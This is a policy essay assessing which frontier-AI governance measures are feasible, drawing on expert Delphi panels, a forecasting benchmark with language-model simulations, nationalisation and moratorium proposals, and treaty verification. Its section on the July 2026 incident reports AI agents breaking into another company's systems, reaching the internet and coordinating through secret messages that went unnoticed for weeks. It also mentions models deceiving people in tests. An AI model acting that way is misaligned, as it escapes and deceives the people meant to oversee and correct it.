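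The experts weren't very hopeful about any of the categories, and judged most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that don't depend on the federal government, such as a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in a model.

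This order resembles a ranking by distance, with measures close to 2025 practice at the top and new compulsory duties at the bottom. But the measures at the bottom would also burden companies the most, so the panel's ratings can't separate the effect of distance from that of burden any better than the comparison of SB 1047 with SB 53 could. The experts may also have assumed that distance matters when they made their ratings. An expert who assumes that voluntary standards are easy to adopt because companies already have some will rate them as feasible, and that rating is not independent evidence that distance matters.

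President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the month the study began. By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories, and the news may have influenced them as much as one another's answers did.

Almost two years later, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on catastrophic AI risk, which is consistent with the forecast, although most of the five to ten years remain. States and companies have done more, as the panel's results suggested they might, with disclosure laws in California and New York and the White House accord.

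The experts' low rating for mandatory audits looks less secure now that Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, which it did in July 2026, 17 months after the last round. But one state's law doesn't show that Congress would pass a similar one, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The experts were also rating how well each measure would change developers' incentives, so a low rating did not mean they expected every legislature to reject it.

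In September 2026 six leading companies promised to hire outside auditors. The panel had given a poor rating to a legal duty to do much the same thing, so the obstacle seems to have been the legal requirement more than the auditing itself. A measure of distance based only on what auditors do would not capture this difference.

### What European experts wanted and what they expected

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that tries to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. In the spring of 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 29 people taking part in all. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and only three came from industry.

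In the first round, participants scored statements about the future from 1 to 5 on probability and on desirability. The table gives the average scores for six statements about policy. The statement that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up averaged 4.18 for probability, higher than any of these six.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | 0.68 |
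| The AI Act's risk-based approach copes with more capable models | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.60 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's success in AI | 3.09 | 3.95 | 0.86 |
| Strong global treaties or governing bodies for AI exist by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 | 1.47 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 | 1.32 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe limits on larger models within a few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | 0.65 |

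Ojanen and colleagues call the difference a desirability-probability gap. Among these six statements, the gap is widest for global governance and citizen panels, both of which would need new institutions. The two statements with the highest probability scores concern an office and a law that the EU had just created. This pattern fits the idea that distance from existing structures lowers the chance of enactment.

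This support is weak, though, because all six probability scores lie close to 3 ("neutral") and come from about 22 people. Severe limits on larger models had the lowest probability score but a small gap, because the experts only mildly favoured them. The experts might have rated such limits as improbable because few influential people wanted them, which has little to do with distance. Governments have not imposed such limits since, as the panel expected.

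In the second round, participants slightly favoured updating the rules for sectors such as health and transport over writing new AI-specific laws, with an average score of 3.58 out of 5. This is a preference rather than a forecast, but it shows that some experts favour staying close to existing law even when they are not asked what would be easy to pass.

Eighty per cent of the panel disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, although the panel thought softer measures were more likely than binding ones. One participant cited Britain, where developers had promised to let the government test models early but, in the participant's view, had not done so. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents probably made the panel more supportive of formal regulation.

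The European panel also rated six options for keeping the EU's rules useful as AI changes. Enough money and staff for enforcement scored highest, with an average of 4.44. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, scored lowest, at 3.39. If the participants are right, a law that extends existing rules can still become less useful after enactment because its enforcement lacks money and staff.

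### Three meanings of "feasible"

An earlier survey seems to contradict the RAND panel. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts, whose fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, biological weapons and discrimination, considered a broad range of these measures effective and technically feasible.

Three measures had the broadest support: outside audits before a model's release, risk assessments before release, and incident reports combined with shared security information. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas the survey covered.

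But a measure can be effective and technically feasible even if no legislature would enact it. The 76 experts judged whether audits could be done and would reduce risk, while the RAND panel judged, among other things, whether an American government would order them.

The same expert could have answered all three questionnaires consistently, believing that auditors know how to examine a model, that the EU should not leave safety to companies, and that Congress will not require audits this decade. Advocates who cite the 2024 survey as evidence that audits are "feasible" mean that auditors could do the work, while a legislator who replies that audits are infeasible probably means that Congress would not pass them.

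Experts' fears about AI are no better as a guide to enactment, because someone can fear a catastrophe and still expect Congress to do nothing. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts with the Delphi method. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

### How much does the jurisdiction explain?

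Expert ratings are hard to check because few are tied to a specific measure, legislature and date. Le and colleagues created GPS-Bench, a benchmark released in September 2026, to score forecasts against official records. It contains the texts of 1,233 laws, bills and other AI policies from many countries. In one task, a language model reads a short account of a measure from 2024 or later and predicts whether the government adopted it.

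Because most AI bills fail, the share of correct predictions is a misleading measure of forecasting skill. A forecaster who predicted failure for all 558 AI bills in Congress would be correct on 97.5 per cent of them but miss every bill that became law. Le and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of adopted measures predicted correctly and the percentage of failed measures predicted correctly. The same forecaster would score 0 per cent on the adopted bills and 100 per cent on the failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is what coin tosses would score on average.

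| What the forecaster knows | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| Only the bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and the events that led up to it | 0.89 |

A statistical rule based only on where a measure came from predicted enactment better than a language model given information about the measure itself. To see how this can happen, suppose a collection holds 100 bills from Congress, 90 of which failed, and 100 policies from other governments, 90 of which were adopted. Predicting that every bill in Congress will fail and every other policy will be adopted scores 0.90, even though it ignores what the measures contain.

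GPS-Bench has a similar imbalance. Some of the difference between jurisdictions is probably real, since Tsebelis's theory predicts that a country with many veto players will pass fewer large changes. But some of it probably comes from record-keeping, because Congress publishes even the bills that die in committee, while databases of foreign policies tend to omit proposals that ministers quietly dropped and list only those that governments adopted.

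The result shows how a test of the claim about distance could mislead. European AI laws differ from failed American bills in dozens of ways, so if a researcher pooled the two, almost any typical feature of the European laws could appear to predict enactment. Comparing bills within one legislature avoids this problem, so the two California bills are more informative than a much larger international sample.

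Le and colleagues also tested the language models on American bills alone. The summaries that the models normally read gave away the outcome for most of those bills, so the researchers gave them only the titles of 329 bills. Three models scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than the pessimist. This suggests that much of the 0.80 score came from knowing the jurisdiction or from hints in the summary. It doesn't show that a bill's content is irrelevant, because a title holds little information.

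Information about earlier events, such as incidents and political disputes, raised the score from 0.80 to 0.89. This fits Kingdon's view that timing matters as much as the proposal. However, the new score is only 0.03 higher than the jurisdiction rule's, and the added information may also hint at whether a measure passed. Experts and journalists write more about measures that succeed, so the researchers can find documented histories for those measures more easily. In one of their tests, requiring such a history excluded the only failed bill because nobody had published an analysis of it.

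None of these tests scored a bill's distance from existing law. Someone could add such a score to the benchmark and check whether it improves predictions among bills from the same legislature. That would test the claim more directly than any of the expert panels did.

### Language models as politicians and voters

The appendix to GPS-Bench also describes an older simulation. Le and colleagues say that the benchmark has replaced it and that they no longer present its results as current claims. The simulation is still worth examining because, unlike the benchmark, it gives separate probabilities for a heavy AI measure and a light one.

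Language models play stakeholders such as politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and research laboratories, each with its own priorities. A politician, for example, cares most about re-election, then about the party's success, the economy and national security, and usually little about AI safety. Each stakeholder scores a measure from −2 to +2 and states how much AI matters to it at the time. Another model, playing the government, weights these answers by the stakeholders' electoral power and estimates the probability that the measure will become law.

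The researchers tested the simulation on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without names or hints about the result. It predicted 37 correctly, or 77 per cent. Its accuracy was 95 per cent on decisions with clear incentives and 66 per cent on the harder ones.

The scoring was fairly generous. If a measure had passed only in part or was still pending, any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent was accepted, so an answer of 50 per cent always counted as correct in those cases.

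Some of the simulation's individual forecasts look good. It gave a ten-year ban on state AI laws a 27 per cent chance, and a safety and liability bill in a state that is home to many AI companies a 35 per cent chance, and both failed. But it also gave a 35 per cent chance to the first law against AI discrimination in a state without a large AI industry, which passed. Many of its errors involved such surprising first laws, which suggests that its forecasts were too low for measures with no precedent. It also made errors on mild measures. For example, it gave a 7 per cent chance to a law that promoted AI and contained no penalties, which passed in part.

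Le and colleagues then asked about two hypothetical measures under different political conditions: a licence for training frontier models in 2028 and a duty to report large training runs.

| Simulated conditions | Training licence | Compute reporting |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| An attack has just hit an electricity grid | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment is high and people blame AI | 0.72 | 0.72 |
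| The economy is shrinking and AI is a source of growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| An election is near | 0.18 | 0.62 |

In the simulation, the reporting duty is about twice as likely to pass as the licence in normal conditions, though neither is likely. After an attack, the two are equally likely to pass. The voting model gave a similar result for a crisis that moves the pivotal voter far enough. If the simulation is right, a policy's distance from existing law and institutions greatly affects its chances before an election or in a recession, but hardly affects them just after a disaster.

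The exact probabilities deserve little trust. The ten in the table take only five values, and several of these recur elsewhere in the simulation's output. It looks as if the language model tends to repeat a few numbers. If so, the two measures that scored 0.82 may not be equally likely to pass. It is also unclear why a shrinking economy would make compute reporting four times as likely. Le and colleagues explain that a licence would conflict with economic growth while a light reporting rule would not, but this accounts only for the licence's low score, not for the rise in reporting's. They treat the order of the measures and the shifts between conditions as their result, not the exact values.

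Even the shift after an attack is uncertain. The researchers built another version of the simulation in which public concern about AI changes from year to year. It matched 15 of 17 real decisions, but in its scenarios for 2026 to 2030, controls on frontier models remained hard to enact even after a cyber incident. That is difficult to reconcile with the 0.82 for a licence after the grid attack, unless that attack was much more serious than the cyber incident.

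Events since then are closer to the second version. Nearly five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had not enacted a licensing requirement or a reporting duty. But a break-in at a technology company is much less frightening than a blackout, so this doesn't refute the 0.82 figure.

### Memory, coding and stubborn agents

A language model may get a past decision right because it read about the outcome during training. GPS-Bench relies mainly on an old OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, whose training data should have ended in September 2021. GPT-3.5 still correctly answered four of six direct questions about outcomes from 2023 or later, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered all six correctly.

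Removing names from the 48 decisions does little to prevent recall, since a model could easily recognise a vetoed frontier safety bill in a state full of AI companies. The researchers therefore tested eight fictional cases and five real ones with the main incentive reversed, and the simulation gave the expected answer every time. For example, moving the vetoed bill to the week after a catastrophic attack raised its predicted chance of enactment to 82 per cent. These tests show that the models can reason from incentives instead of only recalling the past. But the researchers set the expected answers in advance using their own theory of incentives, and no legislature voted on the fictional bills.

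The inputs also depend on human judgement. In one test, Le and colleagues rated 11 measures for public concern and cost to industry. All three with high concern and low cost had passed, including bans on election deepfakes and AI-voiced robocalls, while four of the five with low concern and high cost had failed. The concern ratings came from polls, but the researchers assigned the cost ratings themselves when the outcomes were already known, so they could easily have overestimated the cost of bills that failed. If the ratings are fair, they suggest that bills pass because of low cost and high public concern, an alternative to the explanation based on distance from existing law and institutions.

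Estimates for the same measure also vary. One part of the work gives voluntary company commitments an 85 per cent chance of adoption and the licence 8 per cent, while another part gives them 60 per cent and 4 per cent. Both put voluntary commitments far ahead of the licence, so that ranking is fairly reliable. But the 25-point difference between the two estimates for voluntary commitments is much larger than the 10 points that separate the licence from compute reporting in normal conditions. Multiplying these probabilities by estimates of effectiveness would carry the same uncertainty into the result.

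The simulated stakeholders are also strangely hard to persuade. In a study of the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China, ten of them sent one another 270 arguments over ten rounds, and none changed its position. In a related run, 13 stakeholders agreed on 77 joint projects, none of which included both an American and a Chinese participant. When the researchers required every stakeholder to include a rival, 37 of 72 projects included both. The agreements covered matters such as less advanced chips, but not the most advanced ones.

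Politicians do change their positions, as President Trump did on frontier AI and Governor Abbott did on data centres. A simulation whose stakeholders hold fixed positions will tend to miss such changes, and so underestimate how much a campaign or a shock can affect a bill's chances.

Simulated discussion did not make the forecasts more accurate than a single model's, either. Le and colleagues asked models which groups a policy would help or harm. One model that considered all stakeholders at once scored 0.77 out of a perfect 1. Separate models for each stakeholder scored 0.65, and 0.70 after three rounds of messages between them.

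Forecasting decisions that nobody has made yet avoids the memory problem, but the results take time. Passage is known the same day, but a stalled bill counts as a failure only when the legislature adjourns. The researchers could find only three failures among measures recent enough to postdate a model's training. They have recorded dated predictions for 68 pending measures and plan to score them once the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Most of the American bills will probably have failed by then, so the forecasts for the few that pass will be more informative.

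## How feasible are a state-led AI project and a global moratorium?

Nearly every order, law and promise on frontier AI that governments and companies have adopted fits Cooperative Development. The other two strategies would require much more. A state-led project would put frontier developers under public ownership or direction, and a global moratorium would stop them from training more capable models. SammyDMartin and colleagues ranked them second and third for feasibility in December 2024. Since then, members of Congress have introduced one bill that mentions nationalisation and another that would ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks.

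### How much of a state-led project already exists?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership among the United States, its allies and private companies. Its members would agree on a pilot project, run it, invest more if it worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

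Belfield calls this path incremental and moderate, though it could take decades. Incrementalism is also the usual argument for Cooperative Development, which has a very different goal. The first steps are small, but the fourth would require companies to hand their largest training runs to the joint project, a huge concession even after a gradual start. The main inducement Belfield offers is access to advanced chips, which would be hard to get outside the arrangement.

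The American government already has several of the pieces:

| Part of a state-led project | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls | In place: China can buy some advanced chips, but only under licence |
| Public computing | Partly in place: the Energy Department runs research supercomputers, but companies own the clusters that train frontier models |
| Defence contracts | In place: the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers in 2025 |
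| Security testing | In place, but voluntary |
| Public shareholding | Missing for frontier developers |
| Public direction of research | Missing |

President Trump has shown some interest in the government owning shares in AI companies. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME asked him about investing in the two companies, he answered "I might". His model is Intel, the chipmaker, in which the government bought a stake of about 9.9 per cent for $8.9 billion without taking a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 per cent. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, that share would be worth $70 billion, about eight times what the government paid for its Intel stake.

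A 5 per cent stake with no board seat would give the public some of OpenAI's profits but almost no say in what it builds. The same is true of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June, which would impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund. Strategic Advantage requires the state to direct AI development, and owning part of a company does not guarantee that it can.

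Few of the people who would have to run a state-led AI project seem to want one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "I hope not" when asked about government ownership, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more state involvement, but Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that neither has mentioned nationalisation. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, thinks they want the state to shield them from lawsuits.

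*Soft Nationalization* calls government consolidation of frontier AI "legally, politically, and practically unlikely", partly because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that officials will instead gain control one policy at a time. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already happening in the United States and cites the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order.

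The duty on companies to share test results is weak evidence of a step towards nationalisation, because almost any regulation would count by the same standard. SammyDMartin and colleagues counted this duty as part of Cooperative Development, and Trump revoked it. The June 2026 letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models is better evidence, because officials used it to decide who could use a company's product.

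### The legal powers a takeover would need

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

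The bill tells the department to develop "proposed options" for oversight, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law before the department could nationalise anything, although Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* describes the bill as already giving it that power over technology it considers too dangerous. The bill also doesn't let the department block a model that does badly in tests, because a developer meets the condition for release by taking part and supplying the requested information.

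The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is much closer to current practice than its reputation suggests. It would make existing voluntary tests compulsory, add a very intrusive duty to share information, and commission a study of a far more radical policy. Congress has not enacted it, although a larger draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has sections with the same titles.

A president who took over an AI developer without Congress could lose in court. President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills in 1952, but the owners sued and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. The Trump administration has so far taken stakes in companies with their formal consent, which avoids that problem, even if some of them felt they had little choice.

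Congress could authorise a seizure by statute. The federal government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 under a law that Congress had passed for wartime. But the Constitution requires fair payment for property, so buying all of OpenAI could cost more than the country's annual defence budget. A government that seizes a steel mill also gets most of what makes it valuable, whereas an AI company's value depends much more on its researchers, who could resign.

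The Defense Production Act lets the government direct a company without owning it, by putting government orders ahead of other customers'. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* notes that some people see the Act as a way to "nationalize" industry, although officials also used it in partnership with companies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless the company accepted, within days, the Pentagon's terms for its technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the legality depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. An order to build a different model with fewer safeguards would be much harder to defend in court than an order for a product that a company already sells, which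 looks fairly ordinary.

A president could gain some influence over frontier developers through contracts, chip licences, minority stakes and threats, without a new vote in Congress. This partial version of Strategic Advantage faces fewer veto players than a disclosure law. Full public control would require a statute, so it would face at least as many veto players as any other law. It would also be enormously expensive, and almost nobody in office is asking for it.

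### What moratorium advocates want

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years. Countries would first ban certain activities within their borders, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems, and require a license to train powerful models. They would then agree on a treaty and set up international bodies to supervise it.

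Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and keep advanced chips, except for very small clusters, in monitored facilities. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the draft would cap the training of new models at about a twentieth of that. The researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

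Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a version of the idea, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress three weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet department had hired its staff and written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Afterwards, developers would need the department's approval before releasing a model. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could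 go to prison for up to 20 years.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day it was published, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The summary's definition could have outlawed a product already on sale. The bill instead covers systems that surpass people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

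The bill may still reach existing models through another clause, which bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests. As with SB 1047, the same wording could modestly restrict the industry or halt it, depending on how officials tested for these characteristics.

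Formally, the bill needs the same approvals as a disclosure law. It would make the government pursue international agreements, but the domestic ban could take effect before any were reached. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A legislator who fears losing to China may vote against the bill even though it does not require any other country's agreement.

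*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees at several leading AI companies supported the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the risk of superintelligence seriously, praised the sponsors but called for something more measured. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

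Democratic control will make it easier to get the bill a hearing, but it won't remove the filibuster or Trump's veto. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the relevant Senate committee, wants standards and audits instead. Before 2029, the bill would probably need either Trump to change his mind or 67 senators to support it, and that many seem hard to find while voters prefer mandatory standards to a temporary ban by about three to one.

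### Could anyone check a treaty?

A treaty that capped training runs would have to let each country find out where the others keep their AI chips and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study how to do both, and how to confirm that a government has tested the model it claims to have tested. They conclude that verification is "likely feasible", even at short notice, given substantial political will.

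Some of the methods are simple and could be used immediately. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Other methods would make these visits unnecessary. A chip could prove its location by responding to signals from servers around the world, or a secure processor beside it could record its computations. Scher and Thiergart think one such processor could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but most of the methods they examine need years of research first.

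*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more pessimistic. It rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would come into general use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training.

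The method that governments could use now is politically difficult because it requires them to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable computing sites. Less intrusive methods would be easier to accept, but no one has finished building them.

This is why studies of verification begin by assuming political will. By "substantial political will" Scher and Thiergart mean committed support from key decision-makers. One can picture something like Washington after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress passed the Patriot Act in 45 days and created an agency for airport security within ten weeks. Without commitment of that kind, nobody would open the data centres or pay for the research, and there would be nothing to evaluate. The assumption is reasonable for an engineering question, but it means that the answer is a conditional probability. In symbols,

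P(a verified moratorium) = P(enough political will) × P(verification works | enough political will)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that verification would work 70 per cent of the time if the major powers wanted it enough, and that there is a 4 per cent chance they will in the next few years. The chance of a verified moratorium is then 2.8 per cent. An advocate who quotes the 70 per cent and a sceptic who quotes the 4 per cent may agree on both estimates.

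The two factors also affect each other. Scher and Thiergart suggest that good verification could itself prompt agreements, as it has before, since governments are more willing to promise restraint when they can detect cheating. Research on chips that count operations may be one of the few ways to make a moratorium more feasible without first persuading politicians.

### How good are the precedents?

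States have renounced technologies before, and SammyDMartin and colleagues cited several cases in favour of a moratorium. Most of these cases are less encouraging for AI when examined in detail.

| Technology | What states agreed | An important difference from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Many countries ban cloning people, but no binding global treaty does | Hardly anyone stood to gain money or power from it |
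| Weapons in space | A 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not all weapons | The superpowers already had missiles that could do the job |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty bans them but provides no inspectors | Armies found them hard to control, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making them |
| Chemical weapons | A 1993 treaty bans them and sends inspectors to factories | Ordinary chemical production could continue |
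| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty limits which states may have them | Five states kept theirs, and governments ran the programmes |

States have held back from a technology longest when they did not much want it. They have strong reasons to want frontier AI, which brings in large revenues and has obvious military uses, and the United States and China each see its development as a contest. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying comparison, because the Soviet Union signed it and then violated it on a large scale for years.

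The chemical weapons ban may be the most useful precedent for a cap on AI training, even though SammyDMartin and colleagues judge it only partially successful. Governments used declarations and inspections to separate a forbidden use from a large, profitable and legitimate industry. A cap would similarly have to separate building stronger models from running today's. But it would hurt developers more than the chemical treaty hurt manufacturers, because developers' plans depend on the stronger models.

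*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. After 1945 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, an AI moratorium looks least fair to whichever country is behind, and Trump claims that the United States leads China "by a lot".

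Critics of the analogy with nuclear arms control object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and mostly in private hands, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because people can also learn from failed plans, and bold plans make others easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the claim that a moratorium is feasible because arms control was.

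### What experts expect, and where talks with China stand

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, which collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035 on a 100-point scale, from complete fragmentation to common rules with enforcement in all major countries. More than 80 per cent placed it below the midpoint, and the median was 29.

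More than 70 per cent of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. This is nearly true by definition for a treaty, since a binding treaty is coherent governance, but it is a prediction for an accident. Only 9 per cent expected an accident to have minimal effect. A plurality thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding multilateral rules.

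The respondents came from the council's own members and partner institutes, and 84 per cent of those who gave a location were in North America. Far more claimed expertise in international relations (73 per cent) than in AI's technical development (39 per cent). That balance probably suits a question about whether governments will cooperate, but a panel with more Chinese members might have answered differently.

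The United States and China discussed holding a dialogue on frontier models at their May summit in Beijing, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Cairo Review. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold one (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

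Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's aims for the dialogue include sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

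These agreements do not limit what either country may build. They are inexpensive, quick to set up and close to what rival powers have done before. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. It is debatable whether the hotline helped bring about the treaty. A working incident channel would at least give both governments some practice in telling each other the truth about accidents, which any moratorium would require. However, Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, by which he meant something like a treaty with inspectors.

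### Did the July 2026 incident make distant policies easier to enact?

Theories of sudden policy change predict that a shock can push through proposals that would normally fail. In one simulation, an attack on a power grid raised the odds of a training licence from 8 to 82 per cent. In July 2026 it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,000 agents had reached the internet and coordinated through tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the episode as a reason for the ban.

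| Date in 2026 | What governments and legislators did | New legal duty on developers by December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | None: both are still bills |
| 3 August | The White House finishes its voluntary testing framework | None |
| Early September | House members announce a bill on standards for AI agents | None: the standards would be voluntary |
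| 18 September | California's governor speeds up a law on independent oversight of AI companies | None: the law already existed |
| 23 September | Sanders introduces the superintelligence ban | None: it is still a bill |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | None: it is voluntary |

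The incident changed what politicians proposed far more than what they enacted. Within ten weeks Congress had a bill to require shutdown mechanisms and another to outlaw a whole class of technology. The measures that took effect were promises, talks and the faster use of an existing law. If anything, the record after July suggests that policies close to existing law and institutions have better chances, since a moderate shock produced measures of that kind and left the more distant ones in committee.

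The break-in was only one cause of all this. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from which the FRONTIER Act grew, is stamped 2 June, and the White House framework followed an order of the same date. Alarm about Mythos, the warnings from company leaders in September and the approaching elections also contributed.

The response was weak partly because the incident killed nobody and partly because it did not point clearly to a remedy. Michael, at the Pentagon, found it concerning but said, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening." After the September 2001 attacks, by contrast, almost everyone could see the purpose of an airport security agency. A shock helps a distant proposal most when people can connect the proposal to the harm and the shock alarms whoever holds the veto. Trump, who holds it here, was calling the danger a hoax by mid-September.

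Nuclear history also shows, on a larger scale, that a shock can make an idea respectable for a few years without getting it enacted. One study that Hatz reviews finds that between 1944 and 1951, governments and others gave serious attention to proposals that would normally have looked naive. The great powers adopted none of the plans for international control.

A moratorium could also gain political support before the technology to verify it is ready. A catastrophe could change the pivotal voter's position in a week, but chips that count their own operations would take years to develop. If a moratorium became politically possible in 2027, negotiators would have to rely mostly on physical inspections, whistleblowers and satellite images. They might still get a treaty, since frightened governments accept intrusions they would otherwise refuse, but a lasting one would be more likely if engineers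 had started work on the chips years earlier.

### Treaties that wait for a trigger

Some advocates want states to negotiate a conditional treaty before a catastrophe happens. States would agree now on what they will do if AI crosses a defined danger threshold, and carry on as normal until then. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a pause of this kind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests a related design, in which unsatisfactory audit results could halt a model's development.

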